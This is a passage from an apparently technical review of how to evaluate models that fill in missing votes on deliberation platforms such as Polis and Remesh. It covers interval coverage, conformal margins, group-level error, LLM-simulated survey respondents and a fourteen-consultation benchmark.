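| 100 | 50 | 36 to 54 | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 420 to 480 | 10.9% |

With 100 answers, the expected number is well inside the range that produces a correct interval, but with 1,000 answers it is outside that range, so the interval will be correct only by unusual luck.

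Coverage depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error (half the width of a 95% interval, divided by 1.96). If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 83% of the time. If the bias equals two standard errors, coverage drops to about 48%.

### Coverage on average and coverage where it matters

A single interval either contains the true value or does not, so an evaluator needs many intervals to measure coverage. The evaluator can repeat the whole survey and imputation many times for one question whose answer is known, usually in a simulation. Hou and Wang note that 2,000 repetitions measure a coverage of 95% with a typical error of about half a percentage point. The evaluator can also construct one interval for each of many questions and count how many contain the truth. This measures average coverage across the questions, which may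 be very different from the coverage for any one of them.

In Hou and Wang's example, intervals have 99% coverage on nine tenths of questions and 59% on the difficult tenth. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, which matches the stated level, but an interval for a difficult question has a 41% chance of missing the true answer. Errors can be this uneven in practice. Bang and colleagues found that a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

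Coverage can also depend on how much the analyst aggregates. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, the MRP study that hid a fifth of the municipalities at a time, estimates how far people in Santiago, Chile, travel, but the statistical problem is similar to that of inferring preferences. For demographic cells in the hidden municipalities, its 94% intervals contained only 43% of the observed averages. The intervals included uncertainty about the model's prediction but left out the large differences between individuals within a cell, which make the average of a small cell very noisy.

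In a separate test on five hidden municipalities, the researchers used wider intervals that included this variation. These intervals contained 91% of the 3,149 cell averages and all of the averages for the five municipalities and five socioeconomic groups. Part of the improvement over 43% comes from the wider intervals, not from aggregation. The result for the aggregates is weak evidence because there were only ten of them. If the ten results were independent, intervals with a true coverage of 80% would still contain all ten averages about one time in nine.

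High coverage is not enough, since an interval from 0% to 100% support always contains the truth. Evaluators should report the intervals' width along with their coverage.

### Using past errors to set the margin

Conformal prediction sets margins from the errors a model has already made, without assuming anything about how the model works. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) proposes it for simulated polls about data centres. The procedure for support shares is short:

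1. Collect real survey results for a set of calibration questions.
2. For each question, calculate the difference between the predicted and the real share, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort these errors. With 99 questions and a target of 95%, take the 95th smallest, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95.
4. Add and subtract this error from the prediction for a new question.

If the 95th smallest error is 9 points and the model predicts 52% support, the interval runs from 43% to 61%. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 calibration questions, and with exactly 19 the margin equals the largest error.

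The guarantee holds for any number of questions and any model, however poor its predictions, because a poor model gets wide intervals. It requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which roughly means that each of these questions was equally likely to have been the new one. An organiser who calibrates on old questions about party politics and then asks about identity checks does not have this guarantee.

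The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, any method that guarantees exact coverage for every kind of case must give uselessly wide intervals. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a compromise that requires the right average coverage only for a limited set of features chosen in advance. For example, an organiser could calibrate separately for each topic, but would then need at least 19 questions on every topic for 95% intervals.

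Surveys add a complication because they do not reveal the true share, only an estimate of it. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give this as one reason why standard conformal methods are hard to apply to simulated surveys. Their own method controls the width of the interval through the number of simulated answers. Fewer answers give a wider interval, so the task is to find the largest number that still gives adequate coverage:

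1. For each calibration question, collect human answers and generate a large number of simulated ones.
2. Construct an interval from the first simulated answer, the first two, the first three and so on, making each wider than the usual formula would.
3. At each number, count how often the human average lies outside the interval.
4. For 95% coverage, choose the largest number at which this happens on no more than 2.5% of questions, provided that all smaller numbers also meet the limit.
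5. Generate that many answers for the new question.

The limit on observed misses is 2.5%, not 5%, because the human average is noisy. When an interval misses the true share, the human average falls on the side of the true share away from the interval about half the time, so it lies outside the interval too. Observed misses are therefore at least about half of the real ones, and an observed rate of 2.5% implies a real rate of at most about 5%.

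If the human averages are equally likely to fall above and below the truth, the method guarantees average coverage of at least 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of calibration questions. With 231 questions, the guarantee is only about 86%. Raising it to 94% would take 20,000 questions. Coverage was better in practice when Huang and colleagues repeatedly split 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center into 231 for calibration and 154 for testing. For all eight language models they tried, the estimated miss rates were close to or below the target.

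After correcting for the deliberate widening, the chosen number also measures how many people a model is worth. The best of the eight, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people on the opinion questions, but none was worth more than about 20 on school mathematics questions. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Bang and colleagues, who define a model's worth by its average squared error. All eight models are now old, but for newer ones too, calibration questions and new questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for any particular one.

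### Calibration among people who did not vote

Recorded votes can't show that a model is calibrated for non-voters, just as they can't show that it is accurate for them. In the example with 300 voters among 1,000 residents, the reliability table would look perfect whether 60% or 30% of the other 700 would have agreed. The margin from Rubin's rules and a conformal margin based on recorded votes would also be the same in both cases.

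Using recorded votes as the standard can make a better model look worse. Lequeu and colleagues treat an imputed share as credible if it lies within a 95% interval calculated from the recorded votes. A model that correctly inferred much lower support among non-voters could fail that check.

Multiple imputation can include the kind of sensitivity analysis described earlier. Before drawing the missing votes, the analyst lowers every non-voter's chance of agreeing by a chosen amount. Lowering it by 10 points reduces overall support in the example from 60% to 53%, and a margin of ±5.5 points would then include values below 50%.

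To find out which reduction is realistic, the organiser needs answers from non-voters. The audit sample described earlier can supply them, and the organiser can build a reliability table from the audited pairs alone. If 854 answers fall evenly into four bins, each bin has about 213, enough to detect gaps of more than 6 or 7 points between the stated probabilities and non-voters' actual views. The table still excludes anyone selected for the audit who does not answer.

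## Measuring error group by group

A report on a consultation often says what women, villagers or young people want, as well as what everyone wants. Each of these figures needs its own check, because errors about different groups can cancel in the total. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results. Good candidates are groups that the report will mention, groups that the decision affects most and groups whose members cast few votes. An evaluator who searches through twenty groups afterwards has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" error even if the model has none.
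2. For each group and proposition, calculate the signed error, which is the predicted support share minus the actual one. A positive value means that the model overstates support.
3. Average these errors over the propositions twice, once with their signs and once without.
4. Calculate each group's balanced accuracy and report the lowest.
5. For any two groups that the report compares, subtract one signed error from the other to get the error in the gap.

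Every figure also needs a margin of error. Here is an invented example for one proposition:

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Test votes | 400 | 100 |
| Actual support | 60% | 30% |
| Predicted support | 58% | 49% |
| Signed error | −2 ± 4.6 points | +19 ± 11.3 points |
| True agrees that the model got right | 80% | 70% |
| True disagrees that the model got wrong | 25% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% ± 4.2 | 65% ± 10.0 |

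The model predicts 56% overall support in the test set, close to the actual 54%. But it overstates support among villagers by 19 points and predicts a gap of 9 points between city and village, when the actual gap is 30. The error in the gap is −21 ± 12.2 points.

The worst-group figure here is the villagers' 65%. Lequeu and colleagues use the same measure and connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. They also report equalised odds, which requires the model to predict "agree" at the same rate in every group, both among people who really agree and among people who really disagree. For each of these two conditions, they divide the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, and the smaller ratio is the score. A score of 1 means that the groups' rates are identical under both conditions. In the example, the ratios are 70 /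 80 = 0.88 and 25 / 40 = 0.63, so the score is 0.63.

Lower accuracy for villagers doesn't show why the model does worse for them. They may have cast fewer votes for it to learn from. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble that group. If accuracy among all participants also falls to about 65% when they are reweighted to match the villagers' voting records, sparse records probably explain the difference. The published figure for villagers is still wrong, but the organiser knows that more votes might fix it.

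### Equal accuracy can erase a disagreement

In the earlier example from Lequeu and colleagues, group A backs proposition 1 and rejects proposition 2, group B does the reverse, and a model predicts 50% support for both propositions in both groups. If the model predicts each vote by coin toss, balanced accuracy is 50% in both groups and the equalised-odds score is a perfect 1, even though the model predicts no gap between groups whose support actually differs by 100 points on each proposition.

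An accuracy of 50% would make most evaluators suspicious, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree with good models. Let a be the share of true agrees that the model gets right and b the share of true disagrees that it wrongly turns into agrees. Then

predicted support = b + (a − b) × true support

If a and b are the same in both groups, as equalised odds requires, the model multiplies the gap between them by a − b. An imperfect model therefore always shrinks it. Compare two models where true support is 80% in one group and 20% in the other:

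| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True agrees it gets right | 80% in both groups | 87.5% and 50% |
| True disagrees it gets wrong | 20% in both groups | 50% and 12.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% in both groups | 80% in both groups |
| Lowest balanced accuracy | 80% | 69% |
| Equalised-odds score | 1 | 0.25 |
| Predicted support | 68% and 32% | 80% and 20% |

Model 2 gets both shares exactly right, but Model 1 does better on worst-group balanced accuracy and equalised odds. Those two measures are useful when each person's predicted vote matters, such as when deciding which propositions to show them. For an organiser who wants to report what groups think, the signed errors and the error in the gap matter more.

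### How much of a group's error is noise

When groups have few test votes, even a perfect model can appear inaccurate. Suppose a model knows the true support in five groups exactly, support is near 50% in each, and the evaluator has 25 test votes per group. The observed share in each group has a standard error of √(0.25 / 25), or 10 points. The largest of five such errors, ignoring signs, is on average about 1.57 times the standard error. The largest gap between predicted and observed support would therefore average about 16 points, all of it noise. The highest and lowest signed errors would differ by about 23 points on average. Reducing the average largest gap to 5 points would take about 250 test votes per group.

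Signed errors are right on average, because noise pushes them up as often as down. Measures that ignore the sign or pick out the extremes can only grow. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, several of them built into popular fairness software, and found that noise biases them upwards. For the variance the size of the bias is known. On average,

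observed variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the true variance is 0 but the sampling variance is 100 squared points, so an evaluator would see a spread of about 10 points between groups. Subtracting 100 from the observed variance corrects the estimate.

Bootstrapping, the usual way to get a margin of error, inflates the variance estimate further. The evaluator draws many new samples from the test votes and recalculates the variance each time, but each draw adds a second layer of noise. The recalculated variances average about 200 instead of 100, and the resulting interval can exclude the true value of 0. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. On a well-known income dataset, differences between groups were significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected ones.

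### What the remedies do to the smallest groups

Several methods avoid false alarms, but all of them make it harder to notice a real error in a small group. Suppose the model overstates support by 20 points in one of the five groups.

To estimate how large an error chance alone could produce, the evaluator treats the model's predicted shares as true, simulates 25 votes per group, records the largest error and repeats this thousands of times. With five groups, the largest error exceeds 26 points in only 5% of simulations, so the evaluator investigates only errors above 26 points. This test would miss the group with the real 20-point error about seven times in ten. With 100 votes per group, the same procedure would catch it more than nine times in ten.

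Real answers can also provide a noise benchmark. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and measured how closely the halves' results matched. Since the halves differ only by chance, their agreement shows roughly how well an excellent simulation could score.

**Partial pooling** applies shrinkage to the errors themselves, pulling each group's error towards the average. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), which looks for groups of patients who would benefit from a treatment, pools its estimates because separate ones can exaggerate differences between small groups. If true errors typically vary by 5 points between groups and sampling typically adds 10 points of noise, a group's own data get a weight of 20%, as in the earlier example of districts. If the average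 error is zero, an observed error of 20 points then shrinks to 4.

Pooling can also make the margin of error too narrow. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated a US school test and estimated average scores for racial groups with few students in each state. A standard pooled model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% when they were not. Their model, which estimates separately how much each characteristic's effect varies between states, reached 93% in both cases. But its average error was about 11 points on the test's scale, compared with 5 and 7 for the standard model. Someone who chose between the two by average error alone would pick the one with intervals that are too narrow.

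**Some evaluations set a minimum group size.** The real version of that school test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, publishes a group's average only if the sample includes at least 62 of its students. As a result, in some years more than 40 states had no published result for American Indian and Alaska Native students. Lequeu and colleagues evaluate only groups with at least 25 people. Even a group of 25 has very few test votes on any one proposition. If everyone in the group voted on it and the evaluator hid 15% of the votes, there would be about four test votes.

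Checking ten propositions in each of twenty groups means 200 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about ten would look significant even if the model were perfect. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. The threshold for a significant error would then be about 37 points in a group with 25 votes and less than 4 points in a group with 2,500.

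The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the errors it flags. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 / m, the second with 2 × 0.05 / m and so on, and flags everything up to the last p-value that is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.50, an uncorrected test flags four errors, Benjamini–Hochberg two and Bonferroni one.

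None of these methods can show that a model is right about a small group. An organiser who cares about such a group has to collect more answers from it, for example by giving its members a higher chance of selection in an audit. Until then, it is more honest to put the group's own error and its wide margin in the table than to leave a blank or state that the difference was not significant.

### Simulated respondents and real groups

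In an early study of language models, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate ratings of how warmly people feel towards various groups. According to *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the generated ratings varied too little, and about 32% of the estimated effects had the opposite sign from those in the human data.

A newer finding is that models exaggerate differences between groups. In the US General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained up to 67%. Gaps between groups were two to four times too large. On cross-country questions about values, up to 41% of comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real one was 10 points or less. The simulated samples had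 only about 100 people per question, so noise probably accounts for some of the inflation, but it can't account for the 67%, because sorting 100 random answers into seven groups would explain only about 6% of their variation.

Which groups a model gets wrong depends on the model and the question. On vaccine safety, Huang and Lee found all three of their models less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. But six background characteristics explained 28% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and only 7% in GPT-5.4-mini's, and the two models erred in opposite directions. In the preregistered test in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated responses predicted which questions would divide people along three of four characteristics, but not along ideology. In an earlier pilot, they predicted the direction of the ideological difference on only 12 of 32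 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

#### Correcting group errors with real answers

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested how much real data can help. They gave about 8,000 invented Korean profiles to each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE, and asked about the use of eight digital services. They compared the answers with a national survey in 14 groups defined by sex and age. Then they used 30% of the survey, 2,598 people, to learn how each model's error varied, mostly with age, and subtracted it. They tested the result on the other 70%:

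| Source of the group estimates | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Gemini, uncorrected | 18.3 points |
| EXAONE, uncorrected | 15.1 points |
| The survey's overall figure, used for every group | 11.6 points |
| Gemini, corrected | 4.9 points |
| EXAONE, corrected | 4.4 points |
| The 2,598 real answers alone | 3.6 points |
| The same real answers with shrinkage | 3.5 points |

The correction removed more than 70% of the error, but the last two rows make that less impressive. Simply using the real answers worked better, and before the correction, the simulated differences between groups were less accurate than assuming no differences at all.

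The simulation did help when real answers were very scarce. With about 80 real answers, the corrected panels had errors of 9.3 and 8.5 points, compared with 10.7 for the real answers with shrinkage. This advantage disappeared somewhere between 250 and 860 answers, depending on the model. The correction also worked poorly when Kim and Cho applied it to the following year's survey, with errors of 12.0 and 13.1 points, compared with 6.7 for reusing the previous year's results. These questions are about behaviour, some of which changes quickly, so a correction for more stable opinions might last longer.

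The study also shows how a mismatched label can create an apparent error. Gemini overstated generative AI use among teenage women by 71 points, but all the simulated teenagers were 19, while the survey's ranged from 10 to 19. When Kim and Cho compared the simulated teenagers only with the survey's 75 respondents aged 19, Gemini's average error for teenagers fell from 22.7 to 12.6 points.

#### When a group's reasoning is wrong

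A simulation can also misrepresent how opinions are related within a group. Choi and colleagues studied a 2020 South Korean survey in which people rated true and false claims about COVID-19. They trained a small language model on 74 respondents and simulated the other 1,392. In both the real and simulated data, they measured the correlation between each of twelve characteristics, such as age, education and trust in intuition, and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. They then scored how closely the two sets of correlations agreed, with 1 for a perfect match.

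The best method scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.65. The average error for individuals was 0.61 on the rating scale both for conservatives and for the whole sample, so checking it alone would have missed this drop. Some of the drop may be noise, since correlations among 215 people are less precise than among 1,392. Comparing the conservatives with random groups of 215 would show how much. Choi and colleagues call the differences between groups suggestive.

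#### Errors that models share

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models estimate how people in 12 countries answer 60 survey questions. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels out in comparisons between countries. If the models overstate support by 15 points in both France and Japan, the predicted difference between the two is still right.

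This explains why the average error was smaller for differences between countries (16.6 points) than for single countries (19.9 points). If the errors had been unrelated, the differences would have had the larger error. It also makes disagreement between models a more reliable warning sign for differences. Zerhoudi took pairs of estimates, one clearly wrong by more than 10 points and one clearly not. The models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time for differences between countries, but only 71% of the time for single countries, where the models share more of the error.

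Error that groups share can be partly corrected. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Bang and colleagues adjusted group estimates using the known error for the whole population, which works for the same reason. An organiser could similarly use audit answers from large groups to improve the estimate for a small one. But this removes only the error the groups share, so any error specific to the small group remains. The six models, which include GPT-4o, are also well behind the current best.

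### Groups that labels miss

As with calibration, checking each characteristic separately can miss errors in combinations of them. Suppose these are a model's signed errors in four groups of equal size:

| | Under 45 | 45 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +20 points | −20 points |
| Men | −20 points | +20 points |

The error is zero for women, men, younger people and older people, although every combination of sex and age is off by 20 points. But groups shrink quickly as more characteristics are combined. The Korean survey reached 8,693 people, or about 620 for each combination of sex and age. Adding the country's 17 regions would leave about 37 people per combination, and adding four levels of education would leave nine. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of characteristics to combine. Both settings keep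 the table readable but remove people with unusual combinations from it.

Merging small groups under a broader label causes a similar problem. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) used a multilevel model to estimate physics test scores for 19 subgroups of students whom US universities usually report together as "Asian". At the start of the course, the subgroups' averages ranged from 35% to 51%.

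Some groups have no label in a platform's data. People who distrust social-media companies, for example, may include villagers and city dwellers of every age. An evaluator can look for such camps in the votes, but it is easy to make the test circular by using the same votes to form the camps and to measure the error. Suppose everyone votes on five propositions by tossing a coin, and the evaluator puts people with at least three agrees in one camp and the rest in the other. Average support for each proposition will be about 69% in the first camp and 31% in the second. A model that correctly predicts 50% for everybody would seem to be wrong by 19 points in both camps. On a sixth proposition that was not used to form the camps, support would be about 50% in both.

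Clustering a completed matrix is circular in another way. A model that copies votes between people who vote alike makes them even more alike, so the camps partly reflect its own predictions. A sound test keeps the two uses of the votes apart:

1. Hide some of each participant's votes at random.
2. Form the camps from the remaining recorded votes, not from imputed ones, and then leave them unchanged.
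3. Fit the imputation model to the same remaining votes.
4. Compare predicted and actual support in each camp, using only the hidden votes.

*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* follows the same principle. It finds clusters in one part of the data and fixes which ones to prioritise before evaluating them on held-out people.

Hiding votes leaves fewer for forming the camps. In the French consultation, participants cast about twelve votes each, so hiding a quarter would leave about nine, spread over 559 propositions. Many people would end up in the wrong camp, which makes the camps look more alike than they are and can mask errors about each of them. People with only two or three votes can hardly be placed, so the test mainly measures accuracy for participants who voted often.

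## Tests on the votes of deliberation platforms

Researchers who infer votes for deliberation platforms have usually judged their models by how many individual votes the models predict correctly. In 2022, Konya and colleagues introduced an early example, STUMP, which combines a language model with latent factors. Remesh uses STUMP to fill in missing votes, and Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75–80%.

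Konya and colleagues scored the model on what they call elicitation primitives, basic ways of sampling votes that an organiser can combine into a complete plan. Their main result is that the number of cells in the vote matrix per vote collected rises as a consultation grows, because the number of votes needed per person stays constant. If five votes per person are enough, then with 1,000 participants and 1,000 propositions, 5,000 votes would fill a million cells, or 200 cells per vote. With 10,000 of each, 50,000 votes would fill 100 million cells, or 2,000 per vote.

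Five is a realistic number for this example because STUMP's accuracy stopped improving after about five votes per person. But that doesn't show that five votes are enough, since the model may be unable to use a sixth. For example, a rule that predicts the majority vote for everyone doesn't benefit from a sixth vote either.

The margin of ±1.5 points that Bilich and colleagues reported for an earlier Remesh model also has little evidence behind it. Their data came from about 110 crowdworkers who answered questions such as what they like to do in their free time. The researchers calculated the margin with a fast method and a slow one, and with fifteen votes per person the results differed by only about 0.2 points. The fast method can therefore replace the slow one, but this agreement doesn't show that the margin is right, because both methods start from the same model and share its errors.

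In a 2024 paper, Goldberg and colleagues, including Konya, listed margins of error for results with inferred votes as an unsolved problem and called for an open dataset on which to compare methods. Organisers were already relying on such results. Konya and colleagues explain in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that the percentage agreement Remesh reports combines real and inferred votes. By 2023 the United Nations had used Remesh more than 50 times, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Bolivia. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes calculating overall agreement in the same way, and *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes inferring the missing votes of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

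### Fourteen real consultations

In September 2026, Lequeu and colleagues published a much broader test. It covers seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, and it measures what inference does to the overall picture of opinion as well as to individual votes. The consultations differ enormously in how many votes they offer to check against. These are five of them, with counts from before the researchers discarded neutral votes:

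| Consultation | Participants | Propositions | Cells with a vote | Votes per proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green, Kentucky (Polis) | 2,031 | 896 | 12% | 252 |
| Uber in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 13% | 254 |
| US campus protests (Remesh) | 309 | 1,020 | 2% | 6 |
| German taxation (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 62% | 648 |
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 0.4% | 204 |

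The researchers compared six kinds of model:

- Collaborative filtering, in one version that looks for similar participants and another that looks for propositions with similar votes.
- A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the person's own vote on whichever proposition has the most similar wording. "Ban fake accounts" and "do not ban fake accounts" have similar wording too, so the researchers tried a text encoder trained to represent preferences alongside an ordinary multilingual one.
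- Matrix factorisation, which learns only from votes.
- STUMP, without a component that adapts it to the question under discussion, because only the Remesh data include that information.
- SBGCL, a neural network that treats the consultation as a web of positive and negative links between people and propositions and predicts the missing links.
- The language model Qwen3-8B, on the three consultations that record participants' characteristics.

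Using the 70-15-15 split described earlier, they chose the version of each trained model with the best balanced accuracy.

### Three measures of the collective picture

**Plausible shares.** For each proposition, the researchers calculate a 95% interval from the recorded votes and check whether support in the completed matrix lies inside it. If 111 of 185 voters (60%) agree, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The proposition passes if the completed matrix shows 64% support and fails if it shows 72%. The score is the share of propositions that pass.

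**Consensus distortion.** This measure looks for the group whose support the model misstates most. Suppose these are the real and predicted shares among the test votes on one proposition:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Predicted support | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Size of the error | 10 points | 2 points | 25 points |

The distortion for this proposition is 25 points. If it were 5 points for a second proposition, the average would be 15.

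**Community stability.** The researchers sort a subset of participants into camps using the recorded votes, then sort the same people into the same number of camps using the completed matrix. They compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloé are in one camp and David, Emma and Farid are in the other based on the recorded votes, but Chloé is in the second camp based on the completed matrix. Six people form 15 pairs. Six pairs share a camp in the first grouping, seven in the second, and four in both. By chance, an average of 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs would share a camp in both groupings. The formula uses the average of six and seven, 6.5, as the maximum, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

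### Accurate models with distorted results

Balanced accuracy was a poor guide to all three measures. Across all combinations of model and consultation, it explained 5% of the variation in plausible shares, 13% of the variation in consensus distortion between political groups and 14% of the variation in community stability. These are averages for each method:

| | Balanced accuracy | Other measures |
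|---|---|---|
| SBGCL | Highest | Fifth on plausible shares and community stability, sixth on consensus distortion |
| STUMP | Slightly lower | Much less distortion than SBGCL, and the best compromise overall |
| Collaborative filtering | High | Worst on almost everything except community stability, where it was best with 0.23 |
| Nearest neighbour | Limited | Strong on plausible shares and consensus distortion, worst on community stability |
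| Matrix factorisation | Not singled out | Lowest consensus distortion, at 21.7 points |

No model produced plausible shares for more than 95% of the propositions in any consultation. With two large camps of equal size, an index of 0.23 means that about a quarter of the participants are placed in the wrong camp, compared with half under random sorting. The results for the Europe-wide consultation also varied between its 22 languages. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that no existing method is good enough for democratic use.

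A small calculation shows how balanced accuracy and support shares can come apart. Suppose 80% of people agree with a proposition:

| | True agrees predicted correctly | True disagrees predicted correctly | Balanced accuracy | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Researchers who choose between versions of a model by balanced accuracy have no reason to prefer Model 2, even though its estimate of support is exactly right and Model 1's is 15 points too low. Some of the distortion in the benchmark may therefore come from how the researchers tuned the models. More of it may come from filling in each missing vote with the likelier one, which can turn 60% support into 100%. Averaging the models' probabilities, or tuning the models on errors in support shares, might reduce the distortion without requiring a better model.

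The low percentages of explained variation need some caution too, because they mix differences between models with differences between consultations. Here is an invented case with two consultations and two models:

| | Balanced accuracy | Plausible shares |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation 1, Model 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Consultation 1, Model 2 | 75% | 80% |
| Consultation 2, Model 1 | 80% | 65% |
| Consultation 2, Model 2 | 85% | 75% |

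Within each consultation, the more accurate model also has more plausible shares, but the correlation across all four rows is exactly zero. The benchmark's rankings avoid this problem, at least for models that ran on every consultation. SBGCL's fifth and sixth places are therefore better evidence than the 5% figure that accuracy can mislead.

### More votes per person

In the three consultations with data on participants' personal characteristics, Lequeu and colleagues also gave the models 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all available votes per participant. Balanced accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served group, kept improving as the number of votes rose, as did consensus distortion. The researchers contrast this with the results of Konya and colleagues, who looked only at plain accuracy and found that it levelled off at five votes. Plausible shares, community stability and equalised odds hardly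 changed.

The paper suggests from this that several weaknesses lie in the models' design and not in the shortage of votes. The experiment can support this only within a narrow range, because even the full data contain few votes per person. Participants in the three consultations cast about 15, 20 and 25 votes each on average, and the 70% samples reduce this to about 11, 14 and 17. In the two Remesh consultations, even the complete data cover only 2% of the matrix. Testing whether camps would become stable with 100 votes per person would require denser data, such as some of the Polis conversations, where participants cast more than 100 votes each on average.

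### Recorded votes as the standard

The measure of plausible shares can penalise a model that is right about non-voters. Suppose 60% of a proposition's 185 voters in the French consultation agree with it, but only 45% of the other 8,783 participants would. A model that correctly predicted about 45% support among all participants would fail the check, while one that predicted 60% would pass.

A method can pass this check without learning anything about individuals. If an analyst fills each gap by drawing "agree" with the same probability as in the recorded votes, support barely changes in the completed matrix, and almost every proposition passes. Polis's column averages would pass for the same reason. Failing the check shows that a model has moved the shares away from the recorded votes, but not whether it moved them in the right direction.

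Remesh offers the best evidence on that point. According to Konya and colleagues, it chooses uniformly at random which propositions each participant sees, and it controls how participants divide their time between writing and voting. The recorded votes should therefore be close to a random sample of all participants' votes, apart from people who drop out. The models still failed to reach 95% on any of the three Remesh consultations, and selective voting is a less convincing explanation there than on Polis, which steers people towards some propositions.

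How far they fell short matters more than the fact that they did. If the votes are a small random sample, even a perfect model passes only about 95% of the time, because one interval in twenty misses the true value by chance. In the German tax consultation, where 62% of the cells have votes, a perfect model would pass almost every time because the recorded votes make up most of the true total.

The check is also much stricter when there are more votes. If four out of six votes are agrees, as is typical on Remesh, the interval runs from 30% to 90%. With the same proportion among 648 votes, it runs from 63% to 70%. A model that estimates 75% support would pass with six votes and fail with 648, so a difference in scores between platforms may only reflect the number of votes.

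### Distortion and the size of the test set

Consensus distortion compares real and predicted votes for the same people, so it does not depend on the opinions of people who never voted. Its weakness is that the noise described earlier inflates the largest error among the groups when each group has few test votes.

The two Remesh consultations that include participants' personal characteristics have about six votes per proposition, so a 15% test set contains roughly one vote on each. If the only test vote on a proposition comes from a conservative, both real and predicted support among conservatives in the test set must be either 0% or 100%. The distortion is 0 if the model predicted that vote correctly and 100 points if it didn't. Averaged over many such propositions, consensus distortion is the percentage of votes the model predicts wrongly, so a model that predicts 78% of votes correctly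 would score 22 points, almost the same as the benchmark's best result.

The result therefore depends heavily on which propositions are eligible. A minimum of ten test votes per group, for example, would remove most of the noise, but hardly any proposition in these two consultations could meet it. Both consultations count towards the average of 21.7 points, so that average must include propositions with very few test votes.

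The German tax consultation has about 97 test votes per proposition, or about 19 for each of five equally sized political groups. If opinion within each group is evenly split, a model that predicts the group's true support but no differences among its members would still be off by about 11 points in a typical group and about 18 points in the worst of the five. The errors would be smaller for a model that distinguishes between individuals, or on a proposition that nearly everyone supports.

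The 21.7 points therefore don't show that inference typically misstates a group's support by a fifth. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of their errors, because all of them are tested on the same votes and share much of the noise. Noise also weakens correlations, so the 13% may understate how closely balanced accuracy is related to real distortion between groups.

### Camps in sparse votes

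Community stability treats the camps in the recorded votes as the ones inference should preserve, but in sparse data those camps may be largely accidental. A typical participant in the campus-protests consultation voted on about 20 of the 1,020 propositions. On average, two such people both voted on only 20 × 20 / 1,020 = 0.4 propositions, and about two-thirds of all pairs have none in common. Even two people who each voted on twice as many would share only 1.6 on average. An algorithm that sorts such participants into camps therefore has almost no direct evidence of whether they agree with each other.

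In the German tax consultation, by contrast, participants voted on about 15 of 25 propositions, and any two participants had typically both voted on nine of them. A low score there would be much more worrying than the same score on campus protests, and an average over all fourteen consultations hides this difference.

Evaluators can measure how stable the camps are before any inference. They randomly split each person's recorded votes into two halves, form camps from each half separately and calculate the index between the two groupings. If the halves agree at 0.8 and the completed matrix scores 0.23, the model has probably destroyed real camps. If the halves agree only at 0.2, the recorded votes never contained stable camps. This test somewhat understates the stability of the original camps because each half contains fewer votes than the full data.

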